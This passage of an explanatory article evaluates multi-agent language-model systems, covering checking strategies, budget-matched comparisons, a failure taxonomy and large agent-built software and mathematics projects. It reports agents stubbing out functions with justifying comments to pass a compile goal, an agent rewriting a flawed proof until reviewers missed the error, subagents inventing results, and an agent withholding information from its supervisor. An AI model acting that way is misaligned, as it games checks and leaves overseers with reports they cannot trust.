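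Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long run. They propose rewording the prompt for each vote, adding noise to it or mixing models, but did not test these ideas in the million-step run. They also tried a more general version of MAKER on multiplication, in which some calls propose ways to divide the problem in two and others vote on the proposals, so nobody supplies the steps in advance. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini always multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly and solved about 95% of problems with two six-digit numbers. This is a step towards less regular tasks, but multiplication still has a standard method and a single exact answer.

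### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Articles about multi-agent systems often quote two figures from Kim and colleagues, that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The first figure can't mean 17.2 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed 53% of its tasks on average, and 17.2 times that rate would exceed 100%.

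Kim and colleagues define the factors as the extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in execution traces. They also define a task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and estimate it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below shows the task-level factor calculated from the study's average success rates.

| Arrangement | Factor from traces | Average success | Failures relative to one agent |
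|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent workers | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Peers | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator with subagents | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Mixture | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

By this measure, independent workers failed 18% more often than one agent, and the other arrangements failed about as often as one agent. The trace factor is also hard to interpret. Independent workers have the highest value, yet they don't coordinate, and the study records no coordination failures for them. The factor on its own also didn't predict success once the regression accounted for other measures (p = 0.658).

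The study's count of error types is better evidence that a coordinator catches some mistakes. Agents left out information they had established in 24.1% of cases when working independently and in 8.3% with a coordinator. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%, and accumulated calculation errors from 23.2% to 18.3%. The mixture had more calculation errors, at 26.4%, and 12.4% of its cases involved coordination failures, compared with 1.8% under a plain coordinator. So a coordinator reduces errors, but by far less than the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

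### Where to put the checks

A result is most worth checking just before other work begins to depend on it. In the question about sixty companies' boards, checking the list of companies protects every later lookup, while checking one lookup protects only one entry. Checks also belong before any action that is hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending an email.

In a simple sequence of steps, the best spacing between checks depends on how much compute each check takes. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each 99% reliable, and a perfect check takes as much compute as one step. If a check finds an error, the system repeats every step since the previous check.

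| Check after every | Steps carried out | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 101 | 101 | 202 |
| 10 steps | 111 | 11 | 122 |
| 100 steps | 273 | 3 | 276 |

Checking every ten steps is the cheapest of the three. With cheaper checks or less reliable steps, it pays to check more often.

A check that rejects good work leads to another attempt, but accepting bad work can do much more damage because later steps build on it and it is unlikely to be checked again. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 10% of bad results and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. When steps are 99% reliable, only about one accepted result in 940 is wrong, and 100 steps in a row succeed about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without the check.

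The same check is much less reliable on a hard step. If the model is wrong 90% of the time, nearly half of the results that pass are wrong, because the system keeps trying until one passes. Repeated rejection is therefore a warning sign, and after a few failures it is safer to try another method or ask a person than to keep sampling.

Running the same check several times may not help. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had a model repeatedly judge whether coding work met specific criteria. On 19.8% of the criteria, the judge was wrong more often than right. For those criteria, a single judgement was correct 10.5% of the time and a vote among three 6.5%. A different kind of check, such as running the program or having a reviewer start with a clean context, is more likely to catch these errors.

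When several reviewers vote, the error rate depends on how their votes reach the coordinator. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine reviewers in three groups, each with a lead who reports to the coordinator. If each reviewer is independently wrong 20% of the time, a direct vote among all nine is wrong 2.0% of the time. If each lead passes on only the group's verdict, the error rate rises to 3.0%, because a two-to-one result then counts as much as a unanimous one. If the leads pass on their vote counts instead, the coordinator can add them up and the error rate stays at 2.0%.

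How much certainty to require depends on what each mistake costs. Accepting a result is worthwhile if the probability that it is right exceeds

*C*_accept / (*C*_accept + *C*_reject)

where *C*_accept is the cost of accepting a wrong result and *C*_reject the cost of rejecting a right one. If a mistake that gets through costs $99 to fix later and repeating the step costs $1, the system should accept only results that are at least 99% likely to be right.

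Agreement among reviewers can make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose five reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If they missed them independently, one error in 100,000 would get past all five. But if 2% of errors are of a kind that none of them can recognise, at least 2% will get through even when acceptance requires a unanimous vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses past votes from 28 models to estimate how often they err together, and uses the estimate in choosing how many votes to require.

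## Judging whether dividing the task helped

Checks, votes and extra agents all use computation, and a system that uses more computation often scores higher however it is organised. When a multi-agent system beats a single agent, the extra computation may be the whole reason. Anthropic's analysis of its own system supports this possibility, since token use explained most of the variation in scores.

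Suppose a single agent solves 40% of a set of tasks, and a team using four times as many tokens solves 60%. With the same number of tokens as the team, the single agent could make four attempts at each task and use a test suite to pick one that works. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, at least one succeeds 87% of the time, and the team is a poor use of the tokens. But the agent may instead solve half the tasks 80% of the time and never solve the other half. It would still average 40%, but four attempts would raise that to only 50%, so the team must be solving some tasks that the single agent can't. The original two scores are consistent with both cases, so the four attempts have to be run to tell which is true.

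### What has to be equal

In a sound test, both systems use the same model, tools and total budget, which includes the coordinator's planning, the briefs and any failed runs. How to measure the budget depends on the purpose. Someone paying for thousands of runs should match cost, while someone waiting for an answer may prefer to match time and let a parallel team use more tokens.

A fair comparison also requires as much work on the single agent's scaffold as on the team's. For Kimi K2.5, having the single agent discard old history removed most of the apparent gain from subagents. Suppose a model working alone scores 60% with a plain scaffold and 75% with one that manages its context better. Someone who compared a team on the second scaffold with a single agent on the first could attribute to teamwork a 15-point gain that came from the scaffold.

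Repeated attempts by the single agent make a good second baseline, provided the method of choosing among them would also be available in real use. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2026 study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved performance, partly because the agents could not tell which attempt had worked. The effect of extra computation on a single agent therefore has to be measured. Repetition can also explain gains that seem to come from teamwork. When Llama-3.1-70B recovered some accuracy on philosophy questions in larger discussion groups, Li and colleagues attributed this to a redundant majority outweighing earlier errors.

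### One agent against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran a test of this kind on questions that require several linked facts, taken from FRAMES and the four-fact portion of MuSiQue. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published prompts contain no documents or search tools, so the models apparently answered from what they had learned in training.

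Each system had a limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. The single agent could use the whole allowance in one call. The five teams divided it among their workers:

- In the sequential team, a planner listed the steps, a separate call did each step, and a final call gave the answer.
- In the parallel team, workers handled separate subtasks at the same time.
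- In the team with roles, two workers tried to solve the question, one collected facts and one looked for pitfalls.
- In the debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other.
- In the ensemble, several agents attempted the whole question and a judge picked one answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers under each limit, averaged over the four models and two benchmarks.

| System | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
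|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Parallel subtasks | 31.8 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| Roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 27.7 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 |

At 500 tokens and above, the single agent had the highest average, and from 1,000 tokens on, the two designs that decompose the question trailed it by about 3 points or more. The single agent's lead was largest with DeepSeek on MuSiQue, where it scored 40.7% at 1,000 tokens and the best team scored 33.4%.

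Three of the teams nearly caught up with the single agent when each system had a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, but the teams used far more of that limit. With Qwen on MuSiQue, the single agent stopped after an average of 1,462 tokens and scored 27.1%, while the ensemble used 6,230 and scored 24.5%. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for unequal budgets, the teams' losses still count because the single agent used fewer tokens, but their wins don't.

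Most of those wins came with Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 5,000 tokens on MuSiQue, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%, but debate's reported thinking-token count was three times as high. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering, its score rose to 45.5%, with about half as many tokens as debate.

The single agent's advantage may also be smaller for newer models. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did about equally well on MuSiQue as a single agent (49.1%) and as a sequential team (48.9%).

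### How sure the difference is

The confidence intervals in Tran and Kiela's paper are too narrow to rely on. The interval for Qwen as a single agent on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens runs from 26.0% to 27.1%, but with 1,175 questions, chance alone gives a margin of about 2.5 points in each direction. Some scores also lie outside their own intervals.

Their error analysis allows a better test, because it records how often the two systems succeeded on the same question at that limit:

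| Result on MuSiQue | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 265 | 209 |
| Only the single agent right | 124 | 96 |
| Only the sequential team right | 72 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 714 | 810 |

Only the questions on which the two systems differ can show which is better. Qwen's two systems differed on 156 questions. If they were equally good, each would win about 78, and chance would rarely take either count outside 66 to 90. The single agent won 96 to 60, a lead of 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 5. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent led by 4.4 points, with an interval from about 2 to 7.

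The same counts show how many questions a test needs. If two systems differ on 13% of questions, as Qwen's did, a test needs about 1,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. With 100 questions, the gap must be about 10 points for the same chance of detection.

The error analysis also suggests why the team lost. Gemini's team mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities in its reasoning as the single agent did. This wider search sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent never considered, but it also led the team away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases that only the single agent got right, the team wrote down the correct answer but did not return it. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of its 72 losses.

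Tran and Kiela had Gemini reword the MuSiQue questions in case the models had memorised the originals. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the single-agent and multi-agent systems both improved by 2 to 3 points, and the single agent stayed ahead. The grading is a weaker point, because the main text says a separate model judged the answers, while the appendix says the model under test graded its own.

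### Limits that do not hold

At the smallest limit, 100 thinking tokens, teams scored up to 8 points higher on average. Much of this advantage came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 36.8% alone on FRAMES and 65.4% as a sequential team. But Google's interface reported 84 thinking tokens for the single agent and 281 for the team, and every team using Gemini 2.5 Pro used at least twice the limit.

Systems exceeding their token limits can't explain all of the teams' advantage. DeepSeek's systems all stopped at 100 tokens, and its team with roles still scored 42.7% on FRAMES, compared with 36.5% for the single agent. Tran and Kiela give this result little weight because no system can reason usefully in so few tokens. The limit also covered only thinking, so if the answers that a team's workers write for one another didn't count, the team could have done some of its reasoning in them.

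Google describes Gemini's thinking budget as a guide, not a hard cap. When Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 tokens, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent was 1,687. Its visible reasoning came to only about 359 tokens, hardly more than when they requested 1,000. They conclude that the reported counts are inflated. But the visible text may be a shortened version of the reasoning, in which case the count could be correct. Outside researchers can't tell, so Tran and Kiela matched the budgets they requested, the one quantity they could control.

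Counting only thinking tokens also leaves out input tokens, which the customer pays for too. Each worker in the sequential team reads the question, the full plan and the earlier outputs again, so a comparison of total cost would have favoured the single agent more.

### What a message can carry

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. It rests on the Data Processing Inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, and has four steps:

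1. Let *Y* be the correct answer and *C* everything a single agent can see.
2. Let *M* be the messages that a team passes on. The agents compute *M* from *C*, perhaps with some randomness, and use no other source.
3. Processing cannot create information about the answer, so *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*). Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
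4. Whoever holds *C* could produce the same messages and then answer from them by the same rule. The lowest error rate achievable from *C* is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from *M*.

Suppose the question is whether Robert Lee ever sat on two boards at once. The filings show that he left one in March 2025 and joined the other in April. If two subagents each report only "Lee, director in 2025", their reports don't contain enough information to answer the question, though a single agent with both filings could answer it. If the subagents also report the months, the team loses nothing relevant to the question. The theorem rules out a gain in information but doesn't determine the size of the loss, which can be zero.

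The theorem also compares ideal readers, who extract everything their material contains. An ideal reader would gain nothing from writing out intermediate steps either, because those steps are computed from the question, but real models gain a lot from it. A team's messages could help in the same way, by putting known information into a form the model can use. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, every worker in the sequential team received the whole question, so the team's losses came from how the models reasoned and what they passed on, not from missing source material.

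In practice, at least one step of the argument often fails. A model may use a long context badly and so work from a degraded version of *C*. The theorem does not establish whether that version is better than *M*, and well-chosen messages can be better. Some inputs, such as the millions of tokens that recursive language models search, are too long for one call, so no single call has *C*. The second step fails with research subagents, because they search for documents the coordinator has never seen and their reports contain new information. A single agent could run the same searches, but the comparison would then depend on budgets and context windows rather than on the theorem. A team with more computation may also do better even with less information, because it can make better use of what it has.

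Tran and Kiela tested the first of these exceptions with Qwen on MuSiQue, at 1,000 thinking tokens. They let the model reason, damaged its written reasoning, and had it answer from the damaged version. They did the same for each call in the sequential team.

| Damage to the reasoning | One agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
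| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The single agent kept its lead when 30% of the reasoning was damaged. With half of it masked or deleted, the two systems scored about the same. The team led by 2.5 points when 70% of tokens were replaced, which is probably a real difference, and by 1.1 points when 70% were masked, which could easily be chance. A likely reason the team overtook the single agent is that it writes down a result after each step, so damage to one step's reasoning doesn't erase the earlier results. The experiment is only loosely related to context rot, because the damage was to the model's own reasoning and not to a long document it had to read. It supports the idea that a team can win when a single agent uses its context badly, but it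 can't show how long a real input has to be before that happens.

### Tracing a failure

Scores show whether a team did worse but not what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a list of failure types called MAST for this purpose. Six experts read about 150 traces from multi-agent systems, without fixed categories, and grouped the problems they found. Three of them then labelled traces separately and revised the definitions where they disagreed. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which is

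κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means that the annotators agreed 94% of the time. Cemri and colleagues then had a language model label more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. The model's agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77.

MAST has fourteen failure modes in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures labelled.

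| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the agent's assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
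| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect checks | 9.1% |

Papers from 2026, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, still quote the group shares (41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%) from an earlier version of the study.

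In one of the sample traces from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with the user's email address. The phone agent read the app's documentation and found that the username had to be a phone number. It tried the email address anyway, without telling the supervisor. The login failed, the supervisor didn't ask why, and it gave up after more failed attempts.

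Several labels fit this trace. The phone agent withheld information and acted against what it had worked out, the supervisor failed to ask for clarification, and the two repeated a step that could not succeed. For repairs, the most important mistake is the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome. A developer could rerun the task from just after the phone agent read the documentation, adding one message to tell the supervisor that the username is a phone number. If the login then succeeds, the missing message was enough to cause the failure, and the remedy is to have subagents report anything that contradicts their brief. If the supervisor ignores the message, the failure has another cause. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists several attempts to automate this search, including AgenTracer, a model trained on runs that researchers had replayed with changes or deliberately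 broken.

Failure labels alone can't show that dividing the task caused a failure. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input both require at least two agents, but together they make up less than 3% of the labels. Repeating steps, missing a requirement and failing to stop are much more common, and a single agent can do all of them. Cemri and colleagues also found some of the failure modes in successful runs. A developer needs traces of a single agent on the same tasks to learn whether dividing them caused the failures.

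Cemri and colleagues used their findings to repair two systems, ChatDev and AG2. ChatDev simulates a software company, and they tested it on writing small programs and on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. AG2 is a framework for conversations among agents, and they tested it on school maths. They tried better prompts in one version and a new arrangement of agents in another. Scores are percentages of tasks solved.

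| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4, maths | 84.75 | 89.75 | 85.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, maths | 84.25 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

ChatDev's gain of 15.6 points could be due to chance, because the percentages correspond to only 8, 11 and 13 programs out of 32. Even after the repairs, ChatDev failed on most of the programs. Its new arrangement sent work back until one agent confirmed that every review comment had been dealt with. This probably used more computation, so a repair needs the same equal-budget comparison as the original team.

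MAST also fits some systems better than others. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied it to three failures in forecasting. In one, later agents accepted weak evidence without checking it, which is clearly a verification failure. In another, the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, which no single mode described well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context, as subagents usually do. Three of MAST's modes, including the loss of the conversation history, do not arise there because they assume the agents share one process. The paper adds new modes, such as agents never discovering another agent's useful abilities.

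## Large projects in software, mathematics and science

Most of the tests described so far used tasks that take minutes or hours. In 2026, companies and researchers also gave agents projects that would take people weeks, months or a year. Few of them ran a single-agent baseline, so the projects show what many agents can produce, but rarely how much dividing the work contributed.

### Three software projects

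Three developers have published first-hand accounts of such projects. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a web browser that agents wrote from scratch for Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes having agents write a compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. All three work for companies that sell coding agents, Carlini and Sumner at Anthropic.

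| | Browser | C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | hundreds | 16 | up to 64 |
| Duration | about a week | two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost of the models | no price given | just under $20,000 | about $165,000 |
| Resulting code | over 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | about 780,000 lines |
| Who chose the pieces | planning agents | each agent for itself | one engineer |
| Main check | a judging agent | test suites and an existing compiler | Bun's existing test suite |

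The compiler and the Bun port both cost about 20 cents per line of code. Lin reports that Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens. Sumner's agents used about 79 billion, mostly cached text that the models reread at a lower price.

### Collisions and stalls

Cursor's agents had equal status at first. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing and claimed a task there, and a lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, so 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three. Cursor then dropped the locks and let an agent's update fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided hard tasks, made small, safe changes instead, and went for long periods without progress.

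Giving the agents different jobs solved most of these problems. Planners explored the code, wrote tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker finished one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh. Hundreds of workers could then change the same code with few conflicts, although Yan advises letting only one agent write. Cursor also tried adding an agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but it delayed the others, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

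Carlini also used locks, without a coordinator, and they worked. One likely reason is that each task had its own lock file, so an agent that claimed one task did not make the others wait. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git forced the second to choose another. The test suites also contained hundreds of independent tests, so each agent could work on a different failure.

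This stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, an operating-system kernel. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini's solution was a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the program could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again. With one faulty file among 1,000, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in ten attempts.

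Different agents could now look for different bugs in different files. Without GCC, they had only one large failure to look at, so GCC was useful for dividing the work as well as checking it. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these pairs required a further search.

The agents in the Bun port initially shared one copy of the code. About two minutes after they began translating its 1,448 Zig files, some of them ran Git commands that set aside or discarded the others' uncommitted changes. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner split the agents across four copies, 16 to each, and banned slow commands and every Git command except committing a specific file.

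Some of Bun's tests use up all the machine's network connections or start about 10,000 processes, so instructions were not enough once the agents began running them. Sumner had the operating system limit the memory and processor time each run could use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

### How one engineer divided the Bun port

Sumner decided the order of the work and wrote the rules for it. He first discussed with Claude for about three hours how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. More agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to make explicit. After a trial on three files, the rest of the work was done in about 50 workflows, which are loops that give each agent a fixed job. One agent wrote each piece of code, at least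 two reviewers with separate contexts looked only for faults, and another agent applied the corrections.

The pieces changed as the port progressed:

1. The agents translated the 535,496 lines of Zig file by file. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts this stage at about two days. None of the code worked yet.
2. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the workflow grouped by file within roughly 100 packages.
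3. They got Bun's individual commands to run, using the error report from each crash as the next task.
4. They fixed the failing tests. In two days, the number of failing test files in the automated system fell from 972 to 23, and a day and a half later every test on Linux passed.

Agents sometimes met a goal without doing the work. When Sumner asked for all the packages to compile, the agents replaced troublesome functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped within a few hours. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and changed the workflows rather than fixing the code by hand.

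The finished port passed all of Bun's tests, which on Linux numbered 60,624 and contained nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests. Users and developers later found 19 new faults, most of them in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line inside a debugging check also added a file to the list that Bun updates while a developer works. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive. Two reviewers comparing the old and new code could easily miss this, and so could tests run on a debugging version.

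The Rust version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. Claude Code has used the port since June 2026. Willison (2026) checked this independently by searching the installed program and found the names of 563 Rust source files. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year, though nobody has tested that estimate.

### What the compiler and the browser can do

Carlini's compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as large programs such as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

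The compiler is not a replacement for GCC, however. Programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. It also relies on GCC to compile a small part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own version exceeds 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini tried hard to remove such limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

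Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' environment. Agents track time poorly and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could detect when it had broken something, and different agents ran different samples, so together they covered all the tests. The test program printed only a few lines and saved the rest to a file, to avoid filling the agents' context windows.

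There is much less evidence about the browser. Lin says that new agents could still understand the code and make progress, and that building a browser is extremely difficult, but gives no test results. Willison (2026) tried the browser, which Cursor calls FastRender, and then interviewed Lin about it in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. It is impressive that the browser runs at all after a week's work, but the number of lines of code is a poor measure of its quality.

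### Google's AI co-mathematician

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people and several layers of agents work together on open mathematics problems. The user discusses the problem with a project coordinator agent, which proposes a research question and goals for the user to approve. It then starts a workstream for each goal, led by another coordinator that can call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. All the agents use Google's ordinary Gemini models and share their work through files and messages.

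Programmed rules stop agents from declaring success too early. A coding agent cannot mark its work as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer accepts it. Each workstream produces a report that every reviewer has to approve. If any reviewer won't, the workstream coordinator can escalate the problem, and the user sees that the report is unfinished. The system also records failed attempts so that agents in later workstreams can learn from them.

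The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question about finite groups. A group can be described by a list of generators and the relations they obey. The question was whether every finite group has such a description in which dropping any single relation would make the group infinite. One workstream tried to prove this and another to disprove it.

In one workstream, an agent searched by computer and found two descriptions that lacked the property. This did not settle the question, because the same group can have many descriptions. The coordinator was preparing to stop with a sharper conjecture when a reviewer noticed a way to prove the original statement. Another review found a gap in the resulting proof, but Lackenby recognised a clever strategy in it and knew how to fill the gap. He then generalised the result, and the system found two minor errors in a final review.

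The division mattered here because the reviewers did not share the coordinator's plan to stop, but the proof also needed Lackenby's knowledge. Two other mathematicians, Gergely Bérczi and Semon Rezchikov, reported useful results. Bérczi received proofs of two conjectures, which mathematicians were still checking in detail when Zheng and colleagues wrote. Rezchikov received a proof of a key lemma and was able to abandon another idea that might have taken him a week to explore. Zheng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and say that some other users found the system less effective.

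Review by language models also caused problems. Sometimes an agent that could not repair an argument kept rewriting it until the reviewers no longer noticed the error. At other times, the agent and the reviewers never agreed, and the arguments got worse with each round. Users learned to trust the results less when they saw such a loop.

### When a stronger model overtakes a scaffold

Epoch AI, a research organisation, also tested the system on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems with definite answers. The system received only the problem, with no help from a mathematician, and had up to 48 hours. It solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on. The 23 included three that no earlier system had solved.

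The gain of 29 points is too large to be due to chance, but the two systems did not have equal budgets. Epoch's usual scaffold gives a model a Python interpreter and a strict token limit, while Google's system had its own tools and no token limit. Zheng and colleagues compare the number of calls per problem to that of a long programming session, but do not give a price. The gain could come from extra computation, better access to published theorems, the reviews or the separate workstreams, and the test does not show how much each contributed.

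Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* shows that simply repeating a run can increase the number of problems a model solves. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. Someone without the answers would need a verifier to benefit from the extra run.

A few months later, new models scored much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 98% score on Tier 4 for the September 2026 model of that name. The company Vellum reproduces OpenAI's comparison, which lists Astra at 97.6%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%. These scores come from a corrected version of the problem set, so they are not directly comparable with the 48%. Mistakes in the original problems may have lowered the score of Google's system, but correcting them would have to add about 50 percentage points for the older model and its scaffold to match Astra.

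OpenAI's score may not come from a single plain model call, since a percentage does not show how many calls or attempts the system made, which tools it had or how it chose an answer. Vellum reports that Astra's scaffold in Codex, the coding product, lets the model keep notes across context windows and search the earlier ones instead of relying on repeated compaction. The mathematics test may not have used this feature. It is therefore safer to say that a newer system overtook Google's than that a model did so without a scaffold.

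OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch keeps the other 20 private. This access apparently didn't help GPT-5 Pro, since five of the eight problems it solved were private. If the corrected set still has a similar share of private problems, Astra must also have solved nearly all of them to reach 97.6%.

In the compiler project, a stronger model made the team of agents more useful because each agent could handle harder pieces. Carlini has tried the project with successive Claude models. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile the Linux kernel. In mathematics, by contrast, a scaffold more than doubled a model's score, but the model still scored well below the newer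 systems.

### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for analysing tables can handle. The agents couldn't find the answers online. The researchers who wrote the papers had worked on the questions for months, and they graded the agents' results as they would conference submissions.

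For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 could work for six days, spend $3,000 on model calls and rent graphics processors for experiments. It decided how to divide the work among subagents. Another subagent reviewed drafts, seeing only the finished paper, and the system could also consult three outside AI reviewing tools. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice about the research.

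The agents did the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Subagents invented or misrepresented results in five cases, but the coordinator, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. The researchers found the literature reviews impressive and the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own.

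Yet both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and drawn conclusions that the evidence did not support. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and, with over 100 hours left, wrote a paper arguing that the kind of solution it had sought did not exist. David Africa, a co-author of the study, observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

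More feedback did not help. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the problems that the human authors later raised. But it listed serious and minor problems together, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. These results also don't show how good the reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

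Neither agent spent even half its budget for model calls, so more money alone would probably not have solved the problem. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that coordinates several agents. This run spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and found a more realistic dataset, but again made no new contribution. The failures are therefore less likely to be due to the particular model or scaffold.

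The experiment has no single-agent baseline, so it does not show whether subagents helped or hurt. Most of the failures concerned decisions the coordinator had to make about the whole project, such as when to abandon an approach. Two questions are also a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They published the reviews so that others could check their judgement.

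### Research with a score

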